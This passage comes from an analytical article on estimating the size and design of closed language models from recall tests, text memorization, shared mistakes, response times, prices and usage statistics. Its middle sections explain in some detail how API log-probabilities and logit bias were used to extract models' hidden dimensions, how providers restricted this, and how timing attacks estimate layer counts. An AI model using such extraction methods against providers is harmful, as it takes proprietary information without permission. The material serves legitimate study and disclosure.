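The rules that give the lowest estimates also fit the open models badly, which is a reason to discount them. Among the rules with an *R*² above 0.9, estimates still range from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion parameters, and the data don't show which rule is right for closed models. Li prefers no penalty because it leaves nothing to tune. That is a sensible guard against picking a rule for its results, but it also treats models like Opus 4.8 most harshly. The published interval accounts for the scatter around one line but not for the choice of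 line. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that GPT-5.5 is probably at least about as large as the biggest open-weight models.

### Completing famous sentences

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a few words from a famous text, such as *Hamlet* or *Alice in Wonderland*, and asks for the next word. This avoids both the answer key and the judge. Nearly every large model was trained on these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect how much each model can memorize.

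Nikolić tested models on 37 popular texts, using fragments of six lengths from 4 to 24 words and 100 random positions for each combination of text and length. A prediction counts as correct if the model gets the word right under any of five phrasings of the request. Each combination gives two numbers, the raw accuracy and the accuracy above a baseline from four obscure recent texts, for a total of 444 per model.

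One method compresses these into a single index, *z*, with principal component analysis, and fits a curve to 19 open-weight models:

*N* = 41.18 · e^(0.62 · *z*)

with *N* again in billions. All 19 are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. When Nikolić held out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. The method therefore halves its estimate to get a lower bound.

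The other method compares a model with each of the 19. It averages the difference in accuracy within each text, then flips the signs of these averages at random to see how often chance would produce a total as large as the real one. If a closed model clearly beats an open one with 111 billion parameters, Nikolić infers that the closed model has at least that many. The final bound is the larger of the two results.

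On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound was never above the true size, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of it, so an analyst can't turn a bound into an estimate by multiplying it by a standard factor. Finding no failures in 16 models is also compatible with a failure rate as high as 17%. Individual comparisons are less reliable than the word "bound" suggests, because about one in ten of the positive decisions among the dense models was wrong, and Nikolić keeps the most favourable of them.

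The method also assumes that all developers train on the famous texts to a similar extent. Nikolić supports this by showing that models largely agree on which texts are easiest to complete, with an average rank correlation of 0.906. This is weaker support than it looks, because the ranking could stay the same even if one company showed its model every one of these texts twice as often as its rivals did. The extra exposure would raise that model's accuracy and make it look too large, while training a model not to recite books would make it look too small.

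Both methods have results for several closed models with reasoning switched off. The sizes from Li's test come from applying his formula to his scores.

| Model | Score on Li's test | Size from Li's formula | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 49 billion | 405 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 28 billion | 49 billion |
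| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.1% | 242 billion | 104 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.1% | 500 billion | 12 billion |

The estimates conflict most clearly for Sonnet 4. Li's 90% interval would end at about 157 billion parameters, far below Nikolić's lower bound of 405 billion. That bound depends on Sonnet 4 beating one of only two open models of that size, both Hermes models from Nous Research, but the curve alone gives 286 billion, which is still above Li's interval. Since Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, Li's figure is very likely the wrong one.

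The gap between the estimates for GPT-4.1 mini is harder to explain. A bound of 12 billion doesn't contradict an estimate of 500 billion, but Nikolić's curve puts the model at 21 billion before halving. If 500 billion were right, the curve's estimate would be about 4% of the model's true size, while its worst underestimate among the 16 open models was 20% of the true size. At least one of the two methods is probably badly wrong about this model. GPT-4.1 mini guesses at almost everything, which may help it on Li's test, and OpenAI may also have discouraged its models from completing published texts.

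Two models with the same lower bound can differ greatly in size, so the bounds don't support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger. Nikolić bases this on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both having a bound of 111 billion parameters. The comparison method also can't return more than 405 billion for any model, because the dense calibration set contains nothing larger.

### Tracing related models by their mistakes

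Wrong answers can also show whether two models are related. If two models both get the year Eliot was founded wrong, they are unlikely to give the same wrong year unless they share parameters or one was trained on the other's outputs. From the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers, Li takes those that both models answered wrongly, excluding refusals, and calculates how often their wrong answers match.

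The median share is zero for models from different companies, and the share for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro is 56%. Li treats 30% or more as a sign of the same underlying network, 10% to 30% as a sign of common ancestry, and less than 10% as a sign of separate training. The test's result matches outside information in one case. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer on eight of nine questions, and Anthropic describes 4.1 as an update made by further training Opus 4.

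This pair also provides a rare check on size estimates for closed models, since further training doesn't normally change the number of parameters. Li's formula gives four readings for what is presumably one size:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49 billion | 209 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 101 billion | 847 billion |

The highest is 17 times the lowest. At least for models that refuse often, the error is much larger than a factor of 3.2.

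Evidence that two models are unrelated is often weak. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both got the same 15 questions wrong without ever giving the same wrong answer, and Li classifies them as separately trained. But if their true rate of matching wrong answers were 18%, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no matches in 15 questions, so common ancestry remains possible. The same test finds no close link between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, also based on a small number of questions.

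High rates between companies are also hard to interpret. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shares 36% to 50% of its joint mistakes with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and models from two other companies. It can't have the same parameters as all of them, and Li suspects that Baidu trained it on text from several other models. Sturb and LawrenceC add that the judge favours the way Claude models cite evidence, which affects which answers count as wrong and distorts comparisons between companies more than comparisons within one.

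Errors in the answer key can also make unrelated models look related. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Until Li corrected the key, two unrelated models that both answered 2017 would have counted as sharing a mistake.

### What size says about capability

How much an analyst could infer about a closed model's abilities from its size depends on whether models of the same size keep improving.

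According to the Densing Law, a trend that researchers proposed in 2024, newer models need fewer parameters to reach the same benchmark scores. The law defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number it actually has. According to Li, the highest density doubles every 3.5 months. At that pace, a new model could match a year-old one with about an eleventh of the parameters.

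Li tested whether factual recall follows the Densing Law. He took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted their scores to both size and release date. If the law applied, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Even at the top of that interval, the size needed for a given score would take more than a year to halve.

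For models of a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, and scores on MMLU by about 0.6. Scores on SimpleQA, which asks only for facts, were almost flat, at 0.03 points a month.

The flat trend in recall is the most robust result in Li's paper. Sturb and LawrenceC tested it in the first version of the paper by adjusting for developer and model family, dropping the models that define the tiers, and changing the scoring rule. The trend stayed flat each time. They object only to Li's claim that he has falsified the Densing Law, which was never meant to cover factual recall.

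They also doubt the law itself, because its creators calibrated it on a family of tiny in-house models and because some of the apparent gain could come from developers spending more compute on small models. The exact rate does look too fast to extrapolate. Doubling every 3.5 months for three years would shrink the required size about 1,200-fold, but Li's own example, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, is only a tenfold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction, though, makes size a poor guide to reasoning ability across generations.

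Two models with similar recall can differ widely in capability. On Li's test, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 68.0%, so his formula estimates both at about 600 billion parameters. But GPT-5.2 is about 26 points ahead on the Epoch index. Refusals may hide some of what GPT-5.2 knows, but the recall scores alone give no sign of the nearly three years of progress between the two models.

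Size can therefore indicate roughly how many obscure facts a model can hold. It can also support a cautious guess about which of two models is more capable if the same company trained both at about the same time and in a similar way. Between companies or generations, differences in training can easily outweigh a tenfold difference in size. An analyst will learn more about what a system can do by testing it on the task.

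## Estimating design from token probabilities, response times and prices

Token probabilities, response times and prices don't depend on whether a model will answer questions, the way recall tests do. They reflect how the model computes and what it costs to run. Token probabilities are by far the most exact of these signals, and providers have largely stopped publishing them for that reason. Anyone can still measure response times and look up prices, but both also reflect chips, software and business decisions.

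### Why token probabilities reveal the hidden dimension

Before a language model picks a token, it condenses what it has computed about the prompt into a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension. It then scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying this list by a fixed table of weights, which has *d* numbers for each token. Finally, it converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while *d* is a few thousand, and at most *d* of the scores can vary independently.

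An invented model with *d* = 2 and a vocabulary of four words shows the effect. Its weights are (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "blue", (1, 1) for "green" and (2, −1) for "gold". If a prompt produces the list (1, 2), the score for "gold" is 2 · 1 − 1 · 2 = 0. Three prompts give these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden list | red | blue | green | gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
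| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 |

An outsider can't see the hidden lists, but she can notice that row C is twice row A minus row B. Any further prompt would also give a combination of rows A and B, because those two lists can be combined to make any other list of two numbers. The number of rows that are not combinations of the others is the rank of the matrix. Here it is 2, however many prompts or words she adds. In general, the matrix of logits is the product of a matrix with *d* columns and a matrix with *d* rows, so

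rank ≤ *d*

With more than *d* varied prompts and more than *d* tokens, the rank normally equals *d*.

APIs return log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a constant that differs between prompts. For prompt A the constant is log(e¹ + e² + e³ + e⁰) = 3.44, so the log-probabilities are −2.44, −1.44, −0.44 and −3.44. These constants can raise the rank by at most one, and subtracting each row's average removes them.

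Computers round their numbers, so in practice no row is an exact combination of the others. Analysts instead look at the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it varies along each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the first *d*, because the rest come only from rounding errors. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models and came within one of the true hidden dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, they got 757, because the model effectively uses only 757 directions.

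### Closed models in 2024

No commercial API returned a full row of the matrix. But in early 2024 OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting, called logit bias, that let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. An outsider could use these two features together to work out the remaining scores.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the hidden dimensions of five of its models. They found 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. The other two were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost $200 and $800 to measure. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right, and estimates for closed models are rarely checked this well. It asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures.

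Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the singular values dropped between index 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the rank and developers traditionally choose powers of two. The first reason is sound, but the second is weak, since OpenAI's own babbage-002 breaks the pattern and 4,608, a multiple of 512, lies inside the measured range. So the data put the hidden dimension at no more than about 4,650, and 4,096 is a plausible guess.

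Providers soon restricted access. According to the first team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the measurement more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial APIs now return only the log-probability of the token the model produced, and that customers can no longer bias the scores.

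A provider could mislead even an outsider with full access. Carlini and colleagues show that adding small random components to the final layer makes GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024. Even without deception, the rank overstates how many independent quantities lie behind the scores if the numbers pass through a narrower nonlinear layer on the way, as *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) points out.

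### From hidden dimension to size

The hidden dimension says little about a model's size until the analyst also knows how many layers it has. For a model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B, a formula from Ellis and colleagues gives

*P* ≈ 2 · *V* · *d* + 13 · *L* · *d*²

where *P* is the number of parameters, *V* the size of the vocabulary and *L* the number of layers. Of the 13, 10.5 comes from the feed-forward networks, which are the part that a mixture-of-experts model has several copies of in each layer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a hidden dimension of 4,096 is compatible with very different sizes:

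| Layers | Feed-forward networks per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 8 billion |
| 64 | 1 | 15 billion |
| 32 | 8 | 47 billion |

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around that many. They added that the total number of parameters could be much higher if GPT-3.5 Turbo is a mixture-of-experts model.

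### One log-probability at a time

Ellis and colleagues try to recover a model's hidden dimension, number of layers and total size under the current restrictions. Their method, NightVision, still relies on the rank argument, but it has to fill in the matrix one entry at a time because the API returns a token's log-probability only when the model produces that token. So NightVision samples repeatedly from prompts that almost any token could follow, until enough of the same tokens have appeared under enough of the prompts.

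To do this for models with billions of parameters, Ellis and colleagues needed to sample more than 200 billion tokens per model, which would cost more than $200,000 at one dollar per million tokens. That is 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 approach would use.

The results are also much less exact. The singular values now decline gradually, so the method relies on finding a bend in a smooth curve. On 32 open models, the average error in the hidden dimension was 23%. NightVision found the exact value for four models and came within 10% for twelve. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, but errors for the hardest dense models ranged from 49% to 64%. Some of these failures probably come from too few samples, in which case the estimate is only a lower bound. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bend appeared well below the true value of 4,096 even at the largest budget.

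To estimate the number of layers, NightVision uses response times. In standard "full" attention, each token in the prompt draws on all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length, *n*. For long prompts, the response time is roughly

*T* ≈ *k* · *L* · *d* · *n*² + *c*

The analyst fits *k* and *c* on open models whose layers and hidden dimension she knows. She then measures how steeply the closed model's response time rises with *n*². If that slope is *m*, the number of layers is *m* / (*k* · *d*). Substituting this into the formula for size, and ignoring the small vocabulary term, gives

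*P* ≈ 13 · *m* · *d* / *k*

An error in the hidden dimension *d* therefore affects the size estimate less than the *d*² in the original formula suggests. If the estimate of *d* is 23% too low, the estimated number of layers is 30% too high, and the estimated size is only 23% too low.

Most of the error must come from the timing. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error in both layers and size was about 53%, even when Ellis and colleagues assumed that the hidden dimension was known. An analyst studying a closed model wouldn't know it. When they used NightVision's estimates instead, the average error in size was about 65%, with a budget of 800 billion tokens.

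It is unclear how well any of this would work on a frontier model, because the largest model tested had 30 billion parameters and none had a hidden dimension above 4,096. Ellis and colleagues also ran the models on their own servers and haven't tested the timing method across varied commercial services. For estimating only a model's size, Li's recall test is far cheaper to run and probably at least as accurate, so NightVision is mainly useful for estimating the hidden dimension and the number of layers.

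The Qwen 3.5 family didn't follow the timing formula and needed a different value of *k* from the other models, probably because it uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers, according to Epoch AI. The other layers use linear attention, which needs computation proportional to the length of the prompt. The *n*² term is then about a quarter as large, so NightVision would miss about three-quarters of the layers.

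### Response time and prompt length

The curvature that causes trouble for NightVision is useful evidence about how a model handles attention. In 2026 Epoch measured the time to first token of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, on prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It turned reasoning off and asked for a one-word reply, so that on long prompts most of the wait was time spent processing the input. It then fitted the same curve to each model:

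time = *α* + *β* · *x* + *γ* · *x*²

where *x* is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens and time is in seconds. The coefficient *γ* measures the curvature that full attention should cause. Epoch later added GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | *α* | *β* | *γ* | 95% interval for *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
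| GPT-6 Astra | 1.48 | 20.48 | 11.63 | 8.62 to 16.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |

(The intervals come from a related fit, not from the one that produced the coefficients.)

The main difficulty is that a request may also wait in a queue. Epoch sent prompts of different lengths in shuffled rounds, so that a busy period would slow short and long ones alike. It also fitted the curve under three assumptions about the noise. The main fit uses a Student-t distribution, which limits the influence of unusually slow requests. The second, a stochastic frontier, adds a random positive delay to every request. The third, a "spike-plus-contention" model, adds such a delay to only some requests. All three gave similar curvature for the two GPT-5.6 models, so a few slow responses to long prompts probably didn't cause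 the curvature.

The slope of the curve, *β* + 2 · *γ* · *x*, is the delay added per extra token of text. For Terra at 0.1 million tokens, it is 5.54 + 2 · 8.03 · 0.1 = 7.15 seconds per million tokens, so another 10,000 tokens add 0.071 seconds. At 1 million tokens, slightly beyond the longest prompt Epoch sent to Terra, the slope is 5.54 + 2 · 8.03 · 1 = 21.6, and another 10,000 tokens add 0.216 seconds, about three times as much. For Sonnet, another 10,000 tokens add about 0.129 seconds at either length.

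On the fitted curves, Terra still responds sooner than Sonnet at nearly every length tested, and Sonnet catches up only at about 900,000 tokens. From the shape of the curves, Epoch concludes that full attention plays a much smaller part in how Claude models process long prompts. The evidence is good for Sonnet, because even the top of its interval for *γ* is less than a fifth of Terra's value. It is inconclusive for Opus, whose response times were so noisy that the interval includes both zero and Terra's 8.03. The contrast between the two companies therefore rests mostly on Sonnet.

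Pricing weakly supports the contrast. OpenAI charges double for input to its GPT-5.6 models when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price per token stays the same at any length. But several methods can flatten the curve, including linear attention, sparse attention (in which each token draws on only a selection of earlier ones) and a sliding window over recent text, so a straight line doesn't show which one Anthropic uses.

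Repeating the measurement can reveal a change in design. Between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, *γ* fell from 11.70 to 4.77, while Epoch's fitted times for short and long prompts imply that *β* rose slightly, from about 10 to about 12. Faster chips alone would have lowered both coefficients, so OpenAI probably changed either how the model handles attention or the software that computes it.

Response times are much less informative about size. In straight-line fits, *β* is 21.8 for Opus and 12.9 for Sonnet. This would mean that Opus has 1.7 times as many active parameters only if Anthropic ran both models on the same kind and number of chips with equally efficient software. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and an outsider can't tell which chips handled a request.

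### GPT-4o's size from price and speed

Price also constrains estimates of a model's size. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (December 2024), Erdil combined price with the speed at which tokens arrive to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters. He started from an unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
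|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100 to 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |

Price alone is an ambiguous guide to a model's size. The crudest method would assume that the two are proportional, which would give GPT-4o 300 billion parameters because it cost a sixth as much as GPT-4. But a provider can also lower the price by serving responses more slowly. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and it can use one reading for a whole batch of users. Larger batches make tokens cheaper but slow down each user's responses. A low price could therefore come from a small model or from large batches, but a low price and high speed together are much harder to achieve with a large model.

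Erdil modeled these trade-offs theoretically, assuming that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour. At GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens, a chip covers its cost if it produces 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second across all its users (ignoring what OpenAI earns on input tokens). He worked out how fast and how cheaply a provider could serve GPT-4 and hypothetical scaled-down versions of it. Since OpenAI presumably charged more than its costs and served GPT-4o at comfortably over 100 tokens a second, he judged that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which he rounded to 200 billion.

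He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. That factor is his rough judgement, and it may be too small. The hypothetical models were scaled-down versions of GPT-4, so they presumably kept GPT-4's ratio of active to total parameters. If GPT-4o uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token, its total could be well above 400 billion at the same price and speed.

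Erdil expected models to grow again, with an 80% probability that most of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a probability of about 60% that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. Without official sizes, neither forecast has a clear result.

### Margins, chips and scarcity

An analyst has to assume a profit margin to infer a cost from a price, and the assumption can be badly wrong. Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, partly because he assumed that Anthropic charged much more than its costs. He thought that without that markup, the price might have covered the cost of serving even a model as large as GPT-4. But The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), citing a report by The Information, puts Anthropic's gross margin for 2024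 at minus 94%, which would mean the company spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it received from customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have been considerably larger than Erdil thought.

Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing that the company kept 12% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the first half of 2026. An invented example shows how much the margin matters. Suppose a closed model sells for $10 per million output tokens, and serving those tokens costs $2 for each trillion parameters.

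| Margin | Cost behind the $10 price | Implied size |
|---|---|---|
| −94% (2024) | $19.40 | 9.7 trillion |
| 12% (first half of 2025) | $8.80 | 4.4 trillion |
| 85% (first half of 2026) | $1.50 | 750 billion |

With the same price and the same technology, the estimate varies by a factor of 13. These margins are company-wide averages, so they may not apply to any particular model. They also mix different kinds of sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token and others pay a fixed monthly subscription. A subscriber who uses Claude heavily may cost far more to serve than they pay.

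The assumed cost of chips matters in the same way. A company that gets its computing at half the price Erdil assumed for an H200 can serve a model roughly twice as large at the same price and margin. Demand also affects costs, because chips sit partly idle when a model has too few users to fill large batches.

Scarcity can raise prices even when costs stay the same. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a shortage of computing power would make access to the most capable models more expensive. Anthropic says in its filing that it is short of computing power relative to demand. An analyst who ignored scarcity could wrongly attribute a higher price to a larger model.

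### Falling prices for the same performance

Prices also change so quickly that a relation between price and model size soon goes out of date. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined archived token prices with records of the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

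They divide this decline into three parts. Open-weight models have thin margins because any provider can offer them, so a faster decline among all models than among open-weight ones suggests growing competition. A separate study of chips gives the contribution of hardware, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rest to better algorithms. Their estimates imply these yearly factors for GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, and for a set of competition mathematics problems:

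| | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total decline in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The factors multiply to give the total. They are rough, since the 90% interval for the total decline runs from 2.4 to 11.5 on GPQA Diamond and from 5.3 to 25.9 on mathematics. (The hardware factor also looks slightly too high. The title of the study behind it says that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.3. The factor for algorithms would then be about 3.5.)

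Better hardware and stronger competition lower the price of a model without changing its size. Together they cut prices by a factor of about 1.7 a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.6 on mathematics. An analyst who fitted price to size on last year's models would therefore underestimate the size of this year's models by roughly those factors. Better algorithms also lower prices, but their effect is harder to correct for. Some of it comes from smaller models matching the scores of larger ones, which is a real change in size that the analyst wants to detect. The rest comes from running the same model more efficiently, which would make her estimate too low.

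No single correction works for all models, either. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year within the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond, but by a factor of only 1.7 within the lowest.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning. A model that writes ten times as many tokens before answering costs ten times as much to run, even if its size and token price stay the same, so the price per token is a better guide to a model's size than the cost of a task.

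Prices alone don't show why a model costs less to serve. Anthropic changed its prices in September 2026, and says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency", and that it preserved its margins. If so, the cost of serving each task fell. That could be because the new model is smaller, because it uses fewer tokens, or because Anthropic found a cheaper way to run it.

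An analyst who still wants to use prices should compare the closed model with open-weight models that several providers sell in the same month. Those models' sizes are public, and competition keeps their prices fairly close to cost. The comparison gives a rough upper limit on the closed model's size if its provider has similar costs and isn't selling at a loss. Anthropic's margin in 2024 shows that she can't take the second condition for granted.

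## Reading capability from usage records

Usage records show what people do with a model, which prices and response times do not. If users increasingly hand over whole tasks instead of working through them with the system, the system may have become better at finishing them. But new users, a redesigned product or growing trust can produce the same change, so usage is much better evidence of what people currently ask of a system than of what it can do.

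Anthropic publishes statistics of this kind in the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in early 2025. They mostly describe how people use Claude, not how much they use it in total. The newest edition is from June 2026, and Anthropic last updated the index's dashboard on June 26.

### From conversations to statistics

The January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, and one million records from the company's API, all from 13 to 20 November 2025. Nothing in the data links one API request to the next, so each API record is a single request and its reply, often from the middle of a longer exchange.

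To protect privacy, a Claude model classifies each transcript using a fixed set of questions, such as how long a competent person would need to do the task without AI and whether Claude completed it. Anthropic also matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET, a US database that lists what workers in each occupation do. More than 3,000 of these tasks appeared in the Claude.ai sample, and the most common, correcting errors in software, made up 6% of it.

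Appel and colleagues compared the classifier's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had sent in as feedback. They claim only that the classifier's answers are "directionally accurate", so a higher average probably means a real difference, but the average itself may be inaccurate.

Anthropic also withholds any figure based on fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts. This is a sensible privacy protection, but it makes the frontier harder to study. If 14 conversations in a million show Claude doing something new and difficult, the published data won't show it.

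The results also depend on which week is sampled. Using hourly data from spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of Anthropic's report each relied on a single week. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in the November 2025 sample to 12% in the February 2026 sample, and Anthropic (2026) attributes part of the fall to winter holidays.

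### The automation share

The classifier sorts conversations into five patterns:

- *Directive*: the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth.
- *Feedback loop*: the user hands over a task and returns corrections as needed.
- *Task iteration*: the user and Claude work through the task together.
- *Learning*: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- *Validation*: the user asks for comments on their own work.

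The automation share is the fraction of all conversations that are directive or feedback-loop. Anthropic calls the other three patterns augmentation. About 3% of conversations in the November sample fit neither group.

A high automation share doesn't mean the tasks are hard. Translating a paragraph into French counts as automation, as Appel and colleagues point out, though it leaves Claude few decisions to make.

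The overall share is also an average over different kinds of users. If group *g* accounts for a fraction *w* of conversations and automates a fraction *a* of its own, then

automation share = sum over all groups of *w*_g · *a*_g

and the total can rise although every *a* stays the same. Suppose, to take an invented case, that experienced users automate 40% of their conversations and new users 50%. Between March and September, the product attracts many new users and nobody changes their habits.

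| | Experienced users' conversations | New users' conversations | Automated | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 800 | 200 | 320 + 100 = 420 | 42% |
| September | 800 | 3,200 | 320 + 1,600 = 1,920 | 48% |

The share rises by six points even though the model and the behaviour have not changed. An analyst can remove the effect by applying March's mix to September's rates, which gives 0.8 · 40% + 0.2 · 50% = 42%, as before. This works only for groups the company reports separately.

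In the February 2026 data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to give directive instructions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

### Automation shares since 2025

The index has recorded these shares:

| Sample | Claude.ai, directive | Claude.ai, automation share | API, automation share |
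|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 27% | 41% | not measured |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | about 75% |

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the jump to August might have come from better models needing fewer corrections, from people learning to delegate, or from a change in the user base, so it may not be a sign of progress.

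Changes in the user base can't easily account for the whole increase. If the 8.7-point gap between new and experienced users already existed in 2025, even replacing every experienced user with a new one would have raised the directive share by only 8.7 points, but it rose by 12. Other changes in the mix of users, such as growth in countries where people delegate more, could also have contributed. The increase also appeared across a wide range of occupations.

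Part of the eight-point rise in the automation share since January came from Appel and colleagues switching their classifier from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. When they reran the August data with the older model, the share was 45% instead of 49%, so the switch may account for up to half of the rise.

The same problem affects the next edition, from January 2026, which used Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier and found that the share had fallen by four points, exactly as much as the earlier switch had moved it. That edition instead suggests that new features, including file creation and persistent memory, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Whichever explanation is right, Claude is very unlikely to have become less capable between August and November.

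In February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52% to 53% and the automation share in the API fell sharply, according to PPC Land. The drop is odd because more programming was moving to the API through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PPC Land attributes the drop to how workflows are classified. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and the index labels each one as a separate task. A call from the middle of a job may look like one step in a collaboration even if the user gave a single instruction an hour earlier. If so, the automation share could fall because people were delegating more.

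Anthropic also tracks how many tasks Claude is used for. In its early data, 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in conversations. That share had risen to 49% by the January 2026 edition and barely changed in February. Because the figure combines all the samples so far, it cannot fall, and some of the increase may come from collecting more conversations.

A task can appear in the data even if Claude does it poorly or it takes up little of the job, so Appel and colleagues weight each task by Claude's success rate and by the time workers spend on it. Data entry workers rank near the top on this measure although only two of their nine tasks appear, because one of those two, entering data from documents, takes up most of their day. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear, but they rank lower than that share suggests because laboratory work is not among those tasks.

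### Success on longer tasks

The January edition also estimates how success changes with task length, which is the closest measure in usage data to METR's time horizons. For each O\*NET task, Appel and colleagues plotted Claude's average success rate against the time a person would need without AI. In the API data, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. The line for Claude.ai would cross 50% at about 19 hours, if it continues that far.

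METR's figures at the time were 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released just after the sample week. The API figure falls between them, but this is weak confirmation because a Claude model supplied both the success ratings and the human times, and nobody ran the same tasks at different lengths.

The API estimate is also hard to reconcile with the averages in the same edition. API records have an average task length of 1.7 hours and a 49% success rate, so success is already below 50% at half the supposed horizon. This is probably because the line is fitted to averages for task categories, where a rare category can count as much as a very common one.

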